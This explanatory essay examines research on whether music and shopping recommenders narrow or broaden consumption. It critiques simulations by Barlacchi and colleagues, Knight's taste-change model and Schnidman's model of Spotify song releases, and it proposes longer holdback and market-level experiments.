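On Last.fm, the more often people followed recommendations, the more evenly they spread their plays over the artists they had played by the end. This was true of all eight recommenders, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people explored more. With one recommender, SpectralCF, listeners mostly divided their plays more evenly among artists they already knew. With another, ItemKNN, little-known artists gained new listeners. On Amazon, the effect on individuals was small.

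Following recommendations had a much larger effect on the concentration of total purchases on Amazon. With SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. When the adoption rate rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee increased by 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%.

Differences between the recommenders may explain a lot of this. Before the simulation, Barlacchi and colleagues measured how much of the Amazon catalogue each one recommended to at least one user. The three that concentrated purchases most sharply in the simulation covered only 1.7%, 4.1% and 7.5% of it, and the other five covered at least 39%. SpectralCF's 1.7% is about 25 items, so it was close to giving everyone the same list, and its effect is better evidence about popularity lists than about personalisation.

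The three recommenders also more than doubled the average overlap between two Amazon customers' purchases. On Last.fm, the largest increase in overlap was about 15%, and overlap fell very slightly over the two years. The homogenisation that Chaney and colleagues warned about therefore hardly appears in the music data.

### Does individual listening narrow over time?

In their 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues call the gains in individual variety from recommendations "illusory". They base this on each person's Gini coefficient, which rose steadily over the 24 months in both datasets, and conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what individuals consume.

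But the Gini also rose when the adoption rate was zero. Nobody in that version of the simulation followed recommendations, so they can't have caused the rise. To find their effect, we have to compare people who follow them with people who don't at the same point in time, as a randomised experiment does. On Last.fm, people who followed recommendations more often had more evenly spread listening at the start and throughout the next two years. Barlacchi and colleagues treat this comparison as misleading and the trend over time as the true effect, which seems the wrong way round.

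Part of the trend may come from the score itself, which covers everything a person has played so far. Suppose someone makes ten plays a month, five of a favourite artist and one each of five artists they have never heard before. After one month, they have played six artists and their Gini is 0.33. After a year of the same habit, they have played 61 artists, the favourite 60 times and the others once each, and their Gini is 0.48. The increase looks like narrowing, even though this person still discovers five artists every month and has never changed how they listen.

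The simulation also encourages repetition in a way besides offering people their past favourites. The formula for unassisted choices makes popular items more attractive to people whose past consumption is more uneven, so uneven listening can become more uneven even without a recommender. When the adoption rate is 1, nobody uses this formula, so the rise at that rate must come from the recommendations, the accumulating record or both.

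Barlacchi and colleagues don't report the Gini separately for each month, a calculation that would remove the effect of accumulation. They also don't report the same score for the real listening records from those two years, so readers can't see whether actual people showed the same trend.

The theoretical model in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) gives another reason not to blame recommendations for every narrowing trend. In the model, people who enjoy one item expect to enjoy similar ones, so their consecutive choices become more similar over time even without recommendations. Recommendations make consecutive choices less similar by providing information about items further from those people already know.

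After filtering, the Last.fm data cover 366 people between 2006 and 2008, before most listeners had subscriptions that let them play almost anything. Every user had to be active for at least three months of each year, which excludes casual listeners. The study shows that different recommenders can have very different effects on the same data, but it is weak evidence that years of recommendations narrow people's listening today.

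### Tastes that change with exposure

In simulations like these, repetition can affect what listeners choose next, but they never come to love a style they disliked at first. That kind of change in taste is central to a model that the marketing researcher Samsun Knight published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026 and summarises for general readers in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*.

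Under the model's assumptions, enjoyment of a style follows an inverted U, rising as the style becomes familiar and then falling as the listener tires of it. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of an unfamiliar style starts at 2 out of 10 and rises by one point with each hearing to a maximum of 8, while a familiar style gives a steady 5. Over a trial of five hearings, the unfamiliar style averages 4, so a recommender that maximises enjoyment during the trial will drop it, even though the listener prefers it by the fifth hearing.

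Knight considers two ways a recommender can go wrong. It may model the effects of familiarity correctly but plan only a few weeks ahead, in which case it stops recommending unfamiliar music too soon. Or it may treat engagement as a fixed sign of quality, ignoring the effect of its own past recommendations. It then keeps playing a favourite until the listener is sick of it, and never collects the data that would show a rest restores the enjoyment. Its predictions can still be very accurate, because they only have to describe how people respond to what it already recommends. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium.

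This second kind of recommender eventually stops exploring, according to *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026). Knight also ran 1,000 simulated trials, in which moderate prediction errors made listeners better off in the long run because they heard more unfamiliar music and got a break from overplayed music. Larger errors made listeners worse off.

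This result depends heavily on the inverted U and on how slowly people move along it. Some evidence supports the curve. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a study of repeated listening, cites research in which the gaps between plays of the same item tended to grow, which suggests increasing boredom. But that evidence is about individual items. Someone can tire of a song within a month and still love its genre for life, and Knight's argument depends on people tiring of whole styles.

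Knight's main example is hip-hop, which radio stations resisted for years. He argues that a recommender in 1978 would have tested it on disco and funk fans, measured low engagement and dropped it. A recommender that gave everyone the same music might well have done so. A personalised one could have found the minority who immediately liked hip-hop, as people at the early block parties evidently did, and recommended it to others like them. It is harder to say whether it would then have reached people who needed years to appreciate the music, and the model can't predict this without data on how fast tastes change.

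The model used no listener data. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, reports a testable prediction that systems that maximise short-term engagement should bore people faster than human editors do. She also describes Spotify's efforts to look further ahead, including a system that uses early signs to estimate whether someone will stay with a new podcast over two months. Two months is longer than most tests last, but Knight is concerned with changes that take years.

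### Songs that labels might not release

Musicians and record labels may respond to recommenders too. Holtz and colleagues point out that shifts in what people consume can change the best strategy for creators. A test can't detect their response if both groups choose from the same catalogue, because a label can't release a song only to the treatment group.

*Playing to the Algorithm* (Schnidman, 2026) estimates the response with an economic model of Spotify. It uses 160 million listening sessions from 2018 to estimate which kinds of songs people play, and combines these with data on 749 songs released in the first nine months of that year that entered Spotify's Top 200. In the model, a label releases a song only if it expects the revenue to cover the cost.

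With random recommendations, 248 of the 749 songs (33%) would have been unprofitable. With recommendations in proportion to popularity, 452 (60%) would have been unprofitable, though some of the other 297 would have earned much more than they really did. Schnidman estimates that listeners would have been 1.9% worse off with random recommendations and 5.3% worse off with popularity-based ones. In his model, personalisation therefore keeps more songs profitable, which fits the evidence from Netflix that a popularity list concentrates consumption.

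The exact numbers depend on assumptions about cost. Schnidman can't observe what a song cost, so he infers it from expected revenue and typical profit margins of 16.5% to 24.4%. A song with a 20% margin becomes unprofitable if its revenue falls by more than about a fifth. If he had assumed larger margins, more songs would have remained profitable. He also notes that labels released some songs whose estimated cost exceeds their expected revenue, so errors in the cost estimates may account for some of the losses.

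The model can remove songs from the 2018 charts but can't add any. Every alternative set of songs is therefore a subset of the real one, so personalisation is bound to appear to produce at least as many songs as any alternative. But labels might have responded to random recommendations by releasing different songs, and some songs that never charted might have succeeded. Because the simulations leave out these possible additions, they also can't support Schnidman's broader conclusion that recommenders have reduced the variety of music. His estimates of how much worse off listeners would be include only the loss of the missing songs, not the annoyance of worse suggestions.

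Schnidman also reports that songs would be eight seconds longer with random recommendations. That is the difference between the songs that survive, which average 210 seconds, and those that drop out, which average 202. The 749 songs that labels released average about 207 seconds, so the surviving songs are only about three seconds longer than the full set.

He argues that Spotify's recommender favours short songs and that labels respond by making them. But he estimates what the recommender favours from which songs people play to the end, and shorter songs are easier to finish. His estimates would describe Spotify's actual recommendations only if Spotify ranked songs by how likely people are to finish them. Songs on the American Hot 100 chart did get shorter as streaming and then recommendations spread, but other things changed at the same time. For example, Spotify pays for a stream once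 someone has listened for 30 seconds, which rewards short songs however people find them.

Since all 749 songs were hits, we can learn little from Schnidman's model about musicians with small audiences, who can release a song for far less than the $1.9 million he estimates as the typical cost. Tastes also stay fixed in his model. In Knight's model, recommendations change people's tastes, but musicians don't respond by making something new. If people learned to like unfamiliar styles, and labels then released more music in those styles, the effect on variety could be larger than in either model.

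### Longer tests, whole markets and outside access

A longer holdback could show whether recommendations change people's tastes. A service would keep a random group on an older recommender for a year or two, compare it with an equally large group on the new one, and train each recommender only on its own group's data. It would then give both groups the same recommender. The analysis would have to include everyone originally assigned, even those who had since cancelled. If the two groups still searched for different music months later, their tastes had probably changed. The differences in the podcast experiment soon shrank, but people had seen that shelf for two weeks at most.

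A long holdback test would also capture changes in the recommender that build up over time. Aridor and colleagues argue that whether recommendations concentrate or disperse consumption depends on how mature the algorithm is, so a two-month result from Netflix may not apply to the previous decade or the next one. Even a long holdback would miss most of the response from musicians, who make songs for the whole service rather than for the users in the test.

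A service could measure effects on hits by assigning each country or city to one of two recommenders. Everyone in a market would then have the same recommender, so songs could spread through charts, friends and retraining as they would after a full launch. With enough markets, researchers could compare how concentrated plays are in the two groups and see how much that varies by chance. They could also see whether local musicians release different music, at least where they depend mainly on a local audience.

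The number of markets limits what a service can learn from this kind of experiment. If it picks one country out of 20 at random for a new recommender, that country has a one-in-twenty chance of showing the largest change even if the recommender does nothing. Assigning ten countries to each recommender would be much more informative. The service would still have to train the recommenders separately. Countries share many of the same hits, so data from one group could otherwise affect the other group's recommender, as seems to have happened in the test that Brennan and colleagues analysed. Even with separate training, international stars would still respond to the world market.

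Access to newer platform data would also let outsiders check whether simulated listeners behave like real ones and whether a published result holds for a different choice of genres, time periods or popularity cut-offs. Barlacchi and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their two datasets are the only large public ones that track what people repeatedly consume over a long period without relying on ratings. This is why a simulation published in 2026 uses listening data from 2006 to 2008.

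Streaming services have also run many randomised tests without reporting how they affected variety. Independent researchers could reanalyse those tests to measure individual diversity, differences between listeners and catalogue concentration, without experimenting on more users. Besides records of plays, they would need to know which group each person was in, what the recommender showed them, and whether the two groups' recommenders trained on the same data.
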